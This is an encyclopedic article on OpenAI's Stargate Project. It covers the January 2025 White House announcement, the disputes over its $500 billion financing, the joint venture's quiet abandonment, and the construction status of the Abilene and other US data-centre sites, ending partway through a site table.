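# The Stargate Project: the January 2025 White House announcement and what came of it

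## What was announced at the White House, and where the plan came from

The Stargate Project is a plan to build data centres in the United States for OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. President Donald Trump announced it at the White House on 21 January 2025, his first full day back in office. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joined him, along with Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese investment group SoftBank, and Larry Ellison, the chairman of the software company Oracle. The plan was for a new company, also named Stargate, to invest $500 billion over four years. Large data centres followed in Abilene, Texas, and elsewhere, but OpenAI got them mainly through separate contracts with suppliers. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI now prefers to lease computing power and describes Stargate as an umbrella term.

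The name Stargate therefore has several meanings. At the White House it meant a joint venture, a company that several firms own for a shared purpose. It later also came to mean a group of data centres, and in politics it became a byword for American leadership in AI. The data centres can exist without the joint venture, so the two should be judged separately.

### Why OpenAI wanted more than Microsoft could supply

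AI companies train and run their models on large numbers of specialised chips, whose computing power the industry calls compute. The chips use so much electricity that firms describe a data centre by the power it draws. The largest sites are measured in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is a billion watts, or about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Some figures give facility power, which is all the electricity a site can draw, including for cooling, while others give IT power, the smaller part that reaches the computers. Because newer chips do more work per watt, analysts sometimes measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work.

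*OpenAI Turns to Oracle for Compute* put the planned capacity of the Abilene site at 1.2 GW. In August 2026, Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* that OpenAI had leased a single campus about eight times that size. Altman had attributed the need for so much capacity to demand. Fortune (2025) quoted him predicting to reporters in Abilene in September 2025 that even the finished site and others like it would not be enough to serve ChatGPT.

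For years OpenAI rented its compute from Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion in the company in return for being its exclusive supplier. By 2024 neither side was happy with the arrangement. Business Standard's *Microsoft-OpenAI ties shows signs of fraying due to concerns over stability*, a New York Times article from that October, reports that OpenAI had spent a year trying to renegotiate for more capacity at lower cost, while Microsoft's executives worried that their own AI work depended too much on OpenAI. *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent* reports that in June 2024 Microsoft had agreed to an exception that let OpenAI sign a $10 billion deal with Oracle. But at the end of the year, The Information reported, Altman still could not get the server capacity he thought he needed to stay ahead of rivals.

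Oracle sells software and also rents out computing power, so it could supply some of the computing power that Microsoft would not. The other two partners in the joint venture brought capital. SoftBank is a holding company with stakes in AI, robotics and telecommunications firms, and MGX is an investor based in Abu Dhabi.

### The first Stargate

The idea predated the joint venture and originally had a different backer, Microsoft. Siegler's *From 'Space Balls' to 'Stargate'* quotes The Information's account, which goes back to 2023. Microsoft and OpenAI had already developed special server clusters for training AI, including some near Phoenix, and after ChatGPT's success they planned much bigger ones. The biggest would have cost an estimated $100 billion, 100 times as much as some of the largest data centres at the time, and would have held millions of AI chips. Microsoft's staff called it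 Mercury, and OpenAI called it Stargate, after the 1994 film.

The plan became public in March 2024, when The Information reported on a Microsoft and OpenAI data-center project that could cost up to $100 billion and launch in 2028 (Reuters, *Microsoft, OpenAI plan $100 billion data-center project, media report says*, 2024). The report relied on three anonymous sources, one of whom had seen Microsoft's cost estimates, according to Freethink's *OpenAI and Microsoft are reportedly planning a $100B supercomputer*.

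Microsoft never paid for that machine. Siegler's *The $500B Phone Call* quotes a later New York Times explanation. Altman was negotiating the $100 billion with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2023 when OpenAI's board unexpectedly fired him. The board took him back five days later, but the episode unsettled Nadella, who decided not to put in the money. People involved were still describing live plans in March 2024, so Microsoft most likely pulled back gradually, and only partly, since it kept building for OpenAI on a smaller scale. In the autumn of 2024, The Decoder reported that Microsoft aimed to give OpenAI about 300,000 of Nvidia's newest processors, in Wisconsin and Atlanta, by the end of 2025.

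Elon Musk had considered the second Stargate's site, in Abilene, as the location of a data centre for his own AI company, xAI. Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and was by now suing it, discussed the site with Oracle and a small developer, Crusoe, but chose to build elsewhere. From June 2024, according to The Information, Oracle and Crusoe developed the Abilene site for OpenAI instead. By the autumn, before Trump won the election, OpenAI was negotiating to lease the whole site, which was expected to have nearly a gigawatt by mid-2026 and had room for two gigawatts if enough electricity could be found.

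Altman lacked the money to turn one large site into the $100 billion programme he had discussed with Microsoft. According to Siegler, raising that much would require foreign investors, which worried the Biden administration, so Altman waited and worked on his ties with Son and MGX. In June 2024, two OpenAI executives met Trump in a Las Vegas hotel, showed him the company's video generator, Sora, and explained how much electricity such tools required. They talked about construction, to appeal to his background in real estate, and about the race with China. The following month, Trump said in his speech accepting the Republican nomination that AI needed twice the electricity the country had.

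### Son's pledge at Mar-a-Lago

Son first publicly promised SoftBank's money on 16 December 2024, when he stood beside Trump at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club in Florida, and said he would invest $100 billion in the United States. *TRUMP EFFECT* (2024), a statement from Trump's team, said the investment would be made over four years and create more than 100,000 jobs in AI and related infrastructure. Trump playfully asked for $200 billion, and Son chuckled and said he would try.

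Son had made a similar pledge with Trump at Trump Tower in December 2016, promising to invest $50 billion and create 50,000 jobs. Trump's team said SoftBank had since invested more than $70 billion, but that is the team's own count, and buying stakes in companies is different from building data centres. It was unclear how SoftBank would pay for the new $100 billion pledge. The group had about $27 billion in cash at the end of September, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Trump, SoftBank CEO announce $100 billion US investment*. Five weeks after that pledge, the promised sum rose to $500 billion.

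### The press conference

The executives and Trump appeared in the Roosevelt Room shortly after 5 p.m. Trump called Stargate "a new American company that will invest $500 billion at least", according to the official transcript, *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (2025). He said it would create over 100,000 American jobs "almost immediately". He presented the investment as a win over China, where he believed the money would otherwise have gone, and said he wanted to keep the technology in the United States.

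Trump, who had declared a national energy emergency the day before, promised to help "a lot through emergency declarations" and to let companies generate electricity at the data centres themselves. On-site power usually comes from gas, and it spares developers the wait for a connection to the public grid. When a reporter asked whether he would cancel President Biden's order opening federal land to data centres, Trump said he would not, since it sounded like something he would like.

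Only Ellison gave physical details. He said ten buildings of half a million square feet each were under construction in Abilene, with ten more to come there and other sites to follow. He had opened by telling Trump that the project "would simply be impossible" without him. Son told Trump that the partners would not have decided to go ahead had he lost, and Altman thanked him in similar terms. This cannot be right for Abilene, where construction had already begun. It may be truer of the larger sum, because the Biden administration was uneasy about foreign capital. Altman had pitched the deal to Trump in a 25-minute phone call before the inauguration. Kang and Metz report in *How Altman sidestepped Musk to win over President Trump* that Stargate had been in the works for months and that Altman and his partners timed the announcement so that Trump could take credit for it.

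Much of the rest of the announcement was about what the computers would be for. Son predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human intelligence, was coming "very, very soon", but he did not regard it as the goal. He said artificial superintelligence would follow and solve problems that nobody had imagined solving. Altman called Stargate "the most important project of this era" and said he was glad that AGI would be built in America. When Trump pressed him on medicine, he predicted that diseases would "get cured at an unprecedented rate". Ellison described a vaccine designed for a single patient's cancer and made by robots in about 48 hours. None of them explained how the money would lead to these results.

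Just Security reported that Son promised to reach $500 billion within five years. But in the transcript of the event he says "within next 4 years, within your term", and the companies' written statement also gives four years.

It is less clear whether the $500 billion included the money pledged at Mar-a-Lago. Son described a single pledge that had grown. He said he had promised $100 billion, Trump had asked for $200 billion, and "now I came back with" $500 billion. Trump said the Stargate money was in addition to a separate pledge of between $100 billion and $200 billion. Adding the two together relies on Trump's account, though Son was the one making the investment.

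### The written statement

OpenAI and SoftBank put the promise in writing the same day, in OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), but in more guarded terms than the speeches. Trump had said "will invest", while the two companies wrote that Stargate "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years", which did not commit the partners to investing that amount. The next sentence is firmer: "We will begin deploying $100 billion immediately." But it sets no deadline for spending the $100 billion, and "deploying" could cover signing contracts or borrowing as well as building.

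The infrastructure was to be "for OpenAI", so a single private company would be the customer, even though the ceremony was about national leadership.

The "initial equity funders" were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX. SoftBank would have "financial responsibility" and OpenAI "operational responsibility", with Son as chairman. The statement did not specify how much each funder would invest or how they would settle disagreements. The omission mattered because the partners later quarrelled over who would control the data centres, as Tom's Hardware reported, and OpenAI's big contracts with Oracle did not include SoftBank.

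A second list named the chip designers Arm and Nvidia, along with Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI, as the "key initial technology partners". Oracle and OpenAI were on both lists, as Oracle would part-own the venture and sell to it, while OpenAI would be an owner, operator and customer. Microsoft, previously the prospective funder, was now a technology partner, though OpenAI promised to keep buying more of its cloud service, Azure.

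The companies also wrote that construction was "currently underway, starting in Texas", and that they were evaluating more sites "as we finalize definitive agreements", so at least some contracts were unfinished. Yet Son had told the White House audience "we signed" the day before, and Kang and Metz report that Altman had told Trump in their call, days earlier, that a $100 billion deal was complete. The partners had probably signed something preliminary. Ten days after the ceremony, OpenAI added a note inviting proposals for land and power and asking architects and engineers to put themselves forward, which suggests that most of the programme did not yet have a site. SoftBank's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) contains the same announcement, followed by the company's usual warning that results may differ materially from forward-looking statements.

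The companies promised more jobs than the president did. Trump said the project would create over 100,000 almost immediately, the same number he and Son had attached to a $100 billion pledge in December, though the investment was now five times as large. The companies' statement promised "hundreds of thousands of American jobs", as Altman did in the room, but gave no date. No one separated temporary construction work from permanent jobs. Fortune put the crew in Abilene at 6,400 that September.

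Stargate was privately funded, as Nover pointed out in *What Stargate means for Donald Trump, OpenAI, and Silicon Valley*, and the statement does not mention government money. The White House setting made the private funding easy to miss.

More seriously, the statement did not say how much of the $500 billion would be equity and how much would be debt. Developers usually borrow most of the cost of a data centre. Stargate's four owners, one of which had never made a profit, would have needed $100 billion of their own money to cover a fifth of the total, or $250 billion to cover half. Musk replied at once that the partners did not have the money.

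The statement also gave no capacity. The figure of 10 gigawatts, later cited alongside the $500 billion, appears in neither the statement nor the transcript. Together the two numbers imply a price of $50 billion per gigawatt, which anyone could compare with what the partners built. In January 2025 the partners had given only the dollar figure, which they could reach by spending more on fewer computers.

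## The dispute over the money, and the fate of the joint venture

### Musk's posts and the replies

Within hours of the ceremony, Musk replied to OpenAI's announcement on X, which he owns: "They don't actually have the money." He added in a second post, without naming a source: "SoftBank has well under $10B secured. I have that on good authority." Altman replied the next morning, according to NBC DFW's *Musk undercuts Trump on Stargate AI investment announcement*. He called Musk "the most inspiring entrepreneur of our time", then wrote that the claim about SoftBank was "wrong, as you surely know". He also invited Musk to visit the first site and suggested that Musk was putting his own companies ahead of the country.

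The invitation did not answer Musk's charge about SoftBank's money, since Oracle and Crusoe had started work in Abilene before SoftBank was involved. Two days after the ceremony, Patel, Knuhtsen and colleagues (2025) judged in *OpenAI Stargate Joint Venture Demystified* that both men were partly right, because SoftBank had nowhere near enough money for the computers but construction in Texas was under way. Only the first phase, part of the promised $100 billion, looked certain to them.

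Musk had reasons to want Stargate to fail. His company xAI competes with OpenAI and had raised billions of dollars the year before. He had sued OpenAI early in 2024, withdrawn the suit and filed another that August, which was still pending. At the time, he led DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting office, and had a White House office and email address. Data Center Dynamics remarked that prominent officials do not usually dispute the flagship announcement of the president who appointed them. A person familiar with the project told CNBC that Musk's post about SoftBank was "far off base" and that he wrote it because of his bad relations with Altman.

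Musk had also used the word "secured" in 2018, when he tweeted that he had "funding secured" to take his carmaker, Tesla, private. The US Securities and Exchange Commission accused him of fraud, and he settled by paying $20 million and stepping down as chairman, according to a Bloomberg article that Data Center Knowledge reprinted as *Musk, Altman Spar Over $100B AI Venture Hyped by Trump* (2025). His motives and record are good reasons not to rely on his unnamed source, but they do not establish whether he was right.

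The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, told Fox News that Americans should take the word of Trump and the chief executives. Trump's staff were reportedly furious with Musk, but when a reporter asked Trump that Thursday whether the criticism upset him, he said it did not and explained, "He hates one of the people in the deal." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *President Trump shrugs off Elon Musk's criticism of $500 billion Stargate plan*, takes this to mean Altman. Neither Leavitt nor Trump explained where the money would come from.

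Nadella, who had decided against paying for the first Stargate, was at Davos that week. Asked about Musk's posts in an interview, he said, "all I know is I'm good for my $80 billion". He was referring to Microsoft's capital spending for the year, which he planned to use on Azure, and said he did not know the details of the Stargate partners' investments. Musk reposted the clip and agreed that Nadella "definitely does have the money" (Pringle, 2025, *Satya Nadella says he's 'good for $80 billion' after Elon Musk claims*).

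### What the partners had in January 2025

Musk's posts were about how much money the partners had in January 2025. Judging Stargate also requires knowing whether they could raise the money later and whether the company they had announced ever invested it.

The owners' planned contributions leaked within days. OpenAI and SoftBank would each put in $19 billion, according to a report by The Information that Reuters summarised in New Straits Times' *OpenAI, SoftBank commit US$19bil to Stargate AI data centre* (2025). The report said Altman told colleagues that OpenAI would hold 40 per cent of the venture, and his comments implied that SoftBank would hold the same. Data Center Dynamics adds, from the same report, that Oracle and MGX would contribute $7 billion between them. The Financial Times reported a lower figure for OpenAI and SoftBank, about $15 billion each, according to SiliconANGLE's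 *New details emerge about Project Stargate as Meta discloses $60B+ AI investment* (2025). It also reported that MGX alone would provide $7 billion, according to Gizmodo's *Report Claims Trump's $500 Billion AI Project 'Stargate' Is Designed to Benefit*.

| | The Information | Financial Times |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | $19 billion | about $15 billion |
| OpenAI | $19 billion | about $15 billion |
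| Oracle and MGX | $7 billion together | $7 billion from MGX, no figure for Oracle |
| Total equity | $45 billion | about $37 billion, plus Oracle's share |
| Missing from the first $100 billion | $55 billion | up to about $63 billion |
| Missing from $500 billion | $455 billion | up to about $463 billion |

The Information's figures do not quite add up. If $19 billion buys 40 per cent, the total equity would be $47.5 billion, so either the percentages are rounded or there was another small investor. On either set of figures, the owners would have paid for less than half of the first $100 billion and less than a tenth of the full $500 billion. IEEE ComSoc's *Can the debt fueling the new wave of AI infrastructure buildouts ever* (2025) later gave a similar split for the $500 billion, about 10 per cent equity and 70 per cent debt, which leaves about a fifth unexplained.

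SoftBank was responsible for raising the debt, according to Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025). The later $400 billion would come from existing investors, new investors and lenders. Axios and Bloomberg both treated the money as overlapping with the $100 billion that Son pledged at Mar-a-Lago, which favours Son's account of a single growing pledge over Trump's account of two separate ones.

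OpenAI would have struggled to fund even its $19 billion share of the equity. It had raised only about $20 billion in its history, some of it as cloud computing credits, and was thought to be losing money, so it would have had to sell more stock or borrow.

SoftBank was better off, with 3.8 trillion yen ($25 billion) in cash at the end of September 2024, according to Bloomberg. It also owned about 90 per cent of Arm, a stake worth roughly $144 billion at Arm's market value at the time. SoftBank could therefore have paid its own $19 billion and had about $6 billion left, but it would have had to borrow or sell part of Arm to pay the other $55 billion.

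Musk's figure was wrong if he meant SoftBank's cash, but it may have been right if by "secured" he meant money formally committed to Stargate. One person told the Financial Times that the partners "haven't figured out the financing, they don't have the money committed". Another said the intent was real but the details were not ready, and that people wanted to do "splashy things" in Trump's first week. Both accounts are hard to reconcile with the companies' promise to begin deploying $100 billion immediately.

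Bloomberg had already described how SoftBank might use project financing to turn tens of billions of dollars into hundreds of billions. With this method, a developer borrows against the income that a particular building will earn, and lenders are repaid mainly from the tenant's rent. Stargate's lenders would therefore depend mainly on rent from OpenAI, which was losing money.

### A company without staff or sites

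Oracle was both an owner of Stargate and its most likely supplier, so its executives regularly discussed the venture on quarterly calls with investors. In March 2025 Ellison said that Oracle had not yet signed a Stargate contract but expected a large one "fairly soon", Data Center Dynamics reported. In June Oracle's chief executive, Safra Catz, said that Stargate "is still in formation", according to CRN's *Oracle Q4 Earnings*. Asianet Newsable also reports her saying that the venture was not formed yet, but that Oracle's business with OpenAI was "part of our future very much so". Oracle could evidently sell to OpenAI before their joint venture was formed.

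In July, the Wall Street Journal reported that the venture had not completed a single data centre deal in the six months since the ceremony (Brown and Jin, 2025, *SoftBank-OpenAI's $500-bn AI project struggles to take off*). It attributed the delay to disagreements between SoftBank and OpenAI over crucial terms, including where to build and how far to use sites tied to SB Energy, an energy developer that SoftBank backs. The partners' new aim was to build a single small data centre by the end of the year, probably in Ohio.

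Siegler's *'Stargate' Gazing* quotes the Journal's finding that SoftBank held the Stargate trademark, while Altman was using the name for projects that the partnership with SoftBank did not finance. Bloomberg had also reported in May that SoftBank's financing talks had run into difficulties because of economic uncertainty over tariffs.

OpenAI and SoftBank replied jointly that they had projects in several states and were "moving at hyperscale and speed", according to The American Bazaar. That same week, OpenAI and Oracle announced 4.5 gigawatts of new data centres. OpenAI called them part of Stargate but acknowledged that SoftBank was not financing any of the capacity. It also redefined Stargate as its "overarching AI infrastructure platform", which included the cloud company CoreWeave and foreign investment in American sites. OpenAI did not mention MGX, one of the four original funders,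 in its post.

By September OpenAI executives were telling Reuters that Stargate covered almost everything the company did with chips and data centres, including projects begun months before the announcement. Seetharaman and Wang also report that OpenAI had not yet drawn on any debt financing. SoftBank's finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, had blamed the delays on long negotiations and on decisions about locations.

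The broader definition made the totals look much better. In *OpenAI, Oracle, and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data center sites*, SoftBank (2025) and its partners counted over $400 billion of investment over three years. Most of that was OpenAI's contract with Oracle, which the companies valued at more than $300 billion over five years. That contract commits OpenAI to future payments to a supplier for computing power, whereas the January statement had described a new company that would invest money itself.

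OpenAI had meanwhile tried to build its own data centres, but lenders would not back projects costing billions of dollars for a company with heavy losses and an unproven business model, according to reporting by The Information summarised in The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*. OpenAI then went back to Oracle and SoftBank, but dealt with each separately. OpenAI and Oracle agreed to share the extra costs if a project ran late or over budget, and to share any savings. OpenAI settled the argument with SoftBank over control by splitting the roles. At a site in Milam County, Texas, SoftBank's energy company would develop and own the project, while OpenAI would sign a long lease and control the design.

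The same February 2026 reporting gives the clearest account of the joint venture. Three people involved called it a "shelved idea" and said it had hired no staff and was not developing any data centres. The Information wrote that the running joke in the industry, even inside OpenAI, was that Stargate had been more of a "vibe" than a master plan.

Three senior executives who had helped launch Stargate left OpenAI in April. The Information identified them as Peter Hoeschele, Shamez Hemani and Anuj Saharan, and Bloomberg Law's *Former OpenAI Stargate Leaders Plan to Join Meta Platforms* (2026) reported that all three planned to join Meta, a competitor of OpenAI. Later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had abandoned the joint venture "in favour of a series of large bilateral deals", according to Newsquawk's *OpenAI's USD 500bln "Stargate" plan to secure computing power is being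 reworked*. Tom's Hardware notes that the newspaper said OpenAI had done this "in practice", so the partners may never have formally dissolved the venture. OpenAI called Stargate an "umbrella for our compute strategy".

There is no public sign that the joint company ever invested any of the $500 billion, or that its owners paid in the $45 billion of equity. Musk's scepticism was justified on this point, although a shortage of cash was only part of the reason. SoftBank could pay its own share but could not agree with OpenAI on who would choose, own and control the sites.

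### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI answered the Financial Times on 29 April 2026 in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age*, arguing that construction had continued even though the project's form had changed. The company wrote that "financing models and partnership structures may evolve", but that what mattered was bringing capacity online at scale and on time. It said it had promised in January 2025 to secure 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029 and had already passed that mark, adding more than 3 gigawatts in the previous 90 days.

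This is a fair defence of the data centres, because OpenAI wanted computing power, and a lease can supply it as well as a jointly owned building can. It explains the promise less well. The January statement was about dollars that a new company would invest, whereas OpenAI now counted gigawatts that it had "secured". According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026), that meant signed contracts for 10 gigawatts, rather than 10 gigawatts of working computers.

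OpenAI was years ahead of the 2029 deadline but behind the schedule the three companies had described in September 2025, when they said they were on a clear path to securing the full 10 gigawatts by the end of that year. Particle.news' *Stargate AI Buildout Stumbles as Partner Disputes Drag On* reports that they had secured about 7.5 gigawatts by then. OpenAI filled the gap with capacity from Amazon and Google, which had no part in the White House announcement.

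### Where SoftBank's and Oracle's money went

SoftBank did find a great deal of money, but used it to buy shares in OpenAI. In April 2025 it agreed to invest up to $40 billion, and planned to pass up to $10 billion of that on to other investors, according to TechInformed. It added $30 billion in 2026, paid equally in April, July and October. That brought its total to $64.6 billion, for about 13 per cent of the company, according to 新浪网's Chinese summary of SoftBank's November results, *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026).

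SoftBank was able to raise money later, though Musk's posts could be read to mean that Son could not find it. It put $64.6 billion into OpenAI, more than three times its reported $19 billion share of Stargate and more than all four owners together had reportedly planned to contribute in equity. Some of that money has probably reached the data centres indirectly, since OpenAI pays for computing power out of the same funds as its salaries and research. Outsiders cannot tell how much, and the full $64.6 billion is only about an eighth of the $500 billion announced.

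SoftBank borrowed heavily to invest in OpenAI. Early in 2026 it took out a $40 billion loan without collateral, due the following March, and in September it said it would repay the remaining $25.9 billion. Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026) reports that it obtained a two-year loan of $11.87 billion from around 20 banks that same month. SoftBank also had a $10 billion margin loan secured by its OpenAI shares, so a fall in their value would reduce both its investment and its lenders' security. It was also considering selling up to $20 billion in junk bonds, which pay more interest because rating agencies consider them riskier.

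Oracle took on a different risk, because it has to provide data centres and chips before OpenAI pays for using them. The contract, worth $300 billion over five years, averages $60 billion a year, more than Oracle's entire revenue of $57.4 billion in the year to May 2025. In July, The Wall Street Journal had reported a lower figure of more than $30 billion a year, with payments starting within three years. Tom's Hardware reports that Oracle sold bonds twice in the second half of 2025, and that some investors complained its statements during the first sale had been misleading. According to Particle.news, by early 2026 Oracle's debt had passed $100 billion, its shares had roughly halved and the rating agency S&P had put it on negative watch. The joint venture would have spread the cost of the buildings among four owners and their lenders, but under the separate contract Oracle could be left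 with the debt if OpenAI could not pay.

OpenAI became more careful about what it would own. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said at Davos in January 2026 that it was deliberately working with partners to protect its balance sheet. In April it paused its Stargate UK project, citing regulation and energy costs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) describes the pause as part of a wider effort to rein in spending before a stock market listing. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the Financial Times that only "the financing environment for OpenAI" had changed.

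OpenAI had just raised $110 billion, $10 billion more than its target, in what Tom's Hardware calls the largest funding round in Silicon Valley's history. But it had reportedly missed internal revenue targets, and some analysts thought it could run out of cash by the middle of 2027. In September Altman ruled out a stock market listing that year, citing safety concerns.

Landlords had doubts too. One person told the Financial Times that they preferred Microsoft to OpenAI as a tenant because Microsoft was "more creditworthy". When OpenAI agreed in August 2026 to lease a campus in Ohio from SB Energy, Nvidia backed the lease. Nvidia and OpenAI had discussed a $250 billion guarantee, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $322b financing for data centre* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars. The final agreement limits Nvidia's liability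 to $105 billion, as 华尔街见闻's *黄仁勋、奥特曼、孙正义"抱团20年"* explains. If OpenAI stops renting, SB Energy must look for another tenant and then consider selling the assets. Nvidia pays only if the proceeds fall short of an agreed value.

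## What has been built in Abilene and at the other US sites

### Who owns the Abilene site

OpenAI rents the land, buildings and computers it uses in Abilene. Lancium, an energy infrastructure company, owns the electrical equipment and the land, a campus of more than 800 acres that the city annexed in 2021, according to Baxtel's *Lancium*. Crusoe leases land from Lancium and puts up the buildings. Oracle rents the buildings from Crusoe and runs its own Nvidia chips in them for OpenAI.

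Crusoe had never built a large data centre before and brought in investors to pay for this one. In October 2024 it announced a venture with Blue Owl, an investment firm, and Primary Digital Infrastructure to fund the first two buildings (Crusoe, 2024). A single tenant had already leased both. Crusoe called it only a "Fortune 100" company, but Data Center Dynamics' *Crusoe signs $3.4bn joint venture with Blue Owl* identifies it as Oracle. The three companies later enlarged the venture to $15 billion and eight buildings, according to Husch Blackwell, a law firm that advised Crusoe. None of this funding depended on the Stargate joint venture, so work could continue while that company had no staff.

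Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists Oracle as the owner of the hardware in Abilene. Epoch AI is a research group that estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. Some summaries name SoftBank as the owner of the Abilene site, probably through confusion with Milam County, where SB Energy is building the data centre and SoftBank is to own the chips.

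### Construction and the gas turbines

Crusoe began work on the Abilene site in June 2024, seven months before the White House ceremony. The first walls went up that September, and thousands of people worked on the buildings around the clock. In September 2025 Crusoe announced that the first two buildings were operational. Cleanview, a firm that tracks data centres and their power plants, found this timeline faster than any other it had measured in *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*.

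The first two buildings in Abilene may not both have been fully operational by 30 September 2025. Crusoe (2025) wrote that day that the "first phase" was up and running, but did not say that both buildings were at full capacity. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* counts only the first as fully operational by then, because satellite images still showed trucks and construction equipment beside the second, which it lists as fully operational from 24 December. OpenAI had been training and running models in Abilene since the summer, on chips that Oracle began delivering in June.

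Crusoe decided to generate some of its own electricity from gas. Developers normally ask the local utility for a connection, but so many had applied that the wait in Northern Virginia had grown from two years to as many as seven, and Ohio's biggest utility had stopped taking requests. The efficient turbines that most gas power stations use also had waits of up to seven years, so Crusoe bought aeroderivative turbines, which are adapted from aircraft engines. It ordered ten in December 2024 and another 19 in June 2025.

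Cleanview reports that Texas approved Crusoe's 360-megawatt (0.36-gigawatt) power plant six days after the company applied. *This permit, common for dry cleaners* (Simon, 2026) found that Texas regulators were letting AI data centres start up thousands of new sources of pollution without public notice or environmental review.

Lockwood describes the gas plant as backup power, but Epoch AI lists gas alongside the grid as part of the site's supply, and thermal images Simon took in late March 2026 show a turbine running. It is less certain that the first two buildings needed gas to be ready so soon, because Epoch AI judged that an existing 200-megawatt substation could power both, and only five of the ten turbines were in place when the first building opened.

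The Information reported that Abilene went offline for days at a time that winter because of faults in its power and cooling equipment. An OpenAI engineer told the publication that Crusoe's strategy of "fail and iterate" had "definitely not been cheap".

The later buildings also took longer. Crusoe started the third and fourth in March 2025 and planned to finish them a year later, but they were at least two months late. Epoch AI estimates that they started operating in late May 2026, while Cleanview, citing a Crusoe press release, wrote that they were still not online in June.

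### How much is running in Abilene

On 17 April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that 0.6 GW was operating at Abilene, based on four buildings that looked complete from above. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 megawatts was operational. Epoch AI then halved its estimate to 0.3 GW and moved the site's expected completion from the third quarter of 2026 to the fourth. The two figures are consistent because Oracle's is for IT power and Epoch AI's is for the corresponding facility power.

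The newest directory entry, dated 1 November, lists all eight Abilene buildings as running. It gives the site's IT power as 824 MW, which is consistent with the planned 1.2 GW of facility power. It also lists computing capacity equivalent to about a million H100s and a capital cost of $31.2 billion.

Oracle's Clay Magouyrk told investors on 10 September that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts, to its customer. He gave no date for the other two. Epoch AI assumed they would take as long as the third building, which it says took seven months from a similar stage of construction. But its own timeline shows eight months for that building, which would move the estimate for the last two from early to late November. Both may well be running by now, but no company has confirmed it.

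Crusoe planned eight buildings for the Abilene campus. Two were under construction in January 2025, and work on the other six began that March. Ellison was right about the buildings' size at the White House, but he overstated their number when he said that ten were under construction and ten more would follow.

### The expansion that went to Microsoft

OpenAI intended to expand beyond eight buildings, and in September 2025 it mentioned a possible 600-megawatt addition near the site. Oracle and OpenAI dropped the idea six months later, after talks dragged on over financing and OpenAI's changing needs, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026). Meta considered leasing the land, with Nvidia's help, but Microsoft took it.

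Epoch AI describes the cancelled plan as 900 megawatts. The difference may only reflect how power is measured, because Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* lists Microsoft's project at 672 megawatts of IT power. Microsoft declined to pay for the first Stargate and is now expanding next to the second, on land that OpenAI gave up. Its two buildings bring the campus to the first ten that Ellison described.

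Epoch AI reports that OpenAI decided to put the capacity at other sites instead. That fits with how much OpenAI later leased elsewhere, but the financing may still have been too difficult.

### Anthropic's campus in Indiana

OpenAI's rival Anthropic reached a gigawatt first. Amazon began building a grid-connected campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about the time Crusoe started in Abilene. Cleanview found from satellite images that the campus passed 1 GW in March 2026, when Abilene had a fifth of that capacity, 200 MW. The Abilene figure counts only IT power, so if the New Carlisle figure covers the whole facility, the ratio is closer to three to one.

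Cleanview concludes that "grid power, not jet engines, delivered the first gigawatt data center". Amazon's New Carlisle site did reach a gigawatt before Abilene, but it is unclear whether grid power was the reason. Abilene also draws on the grid, its winter faults affected cooling as well as power, and Amazon had far more experience of building data centres than Crusoe. The gap has since narrowed, and Epoch AI now lists New Carlisle at 1,037 megawatts of IT power and Abilene at 824, with Elon Musk's Colossus 2 in Memphis ahead of both at 1,246.

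### The sites beyond Abilene

The programme grew mainly through Oracle. OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025) announced the agreement that July without saying where the data centres would be. In September OpenAI (2025) named five sites, which it and its partners had chosen from more than 300 proposals in over 30 states. Oracle was to develop three of them, in Shackelford County, Texas; Doña Ana County, New Mexico; and a Midwest location later identified as Port Washington, Wisconsin. SoftBank was to develop the other two, in Milam County, Texas, and Lordstown, Ohio. A campus in Saline Township, Michigan, followed in the autumn under the Oracle agreement, and Reuters reported that it brought total planned capacity to more than 8 GW.

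All of these sites are smaller than the campus OpenAI agreed to lease from SB Energy in August 2026, on and around a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio. OpenAI (2026) puts the campus at about 8 GW of IT power. The 10 GW reported in headlines is the new energy infrastructure that will support it. The lease roughly doubled the planned total. SB Energy will build, own and operate the data centre under a 20-year lease, and OpenAI will pay only as each part becomes available. The first 800 MW, due in 2028, will mostly use existing power lines. The rest needs new transmission lines and power plants, including a 9.2 GW gas plant that the US government will own and Japan will finance under a trade agreement, according to Techstrong IT. Deutscher puts the cost of the gas plant at $33 billion.

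Most of the figures in this table are Epoch AI's estimates. Those for Pike County come from OpenAI and Deutscher.

| Site | Planned facility power | Planned IT power | Running (IT power) | Power source | Chip owner | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | 0.82 GW | 0.82 GW (0.62 GW confirmed by Oracle) | On-site gas and grid | Oracle | Late 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | 1.4 GW | None by July 2026 | On-site gas | Oracle | November 2028 |
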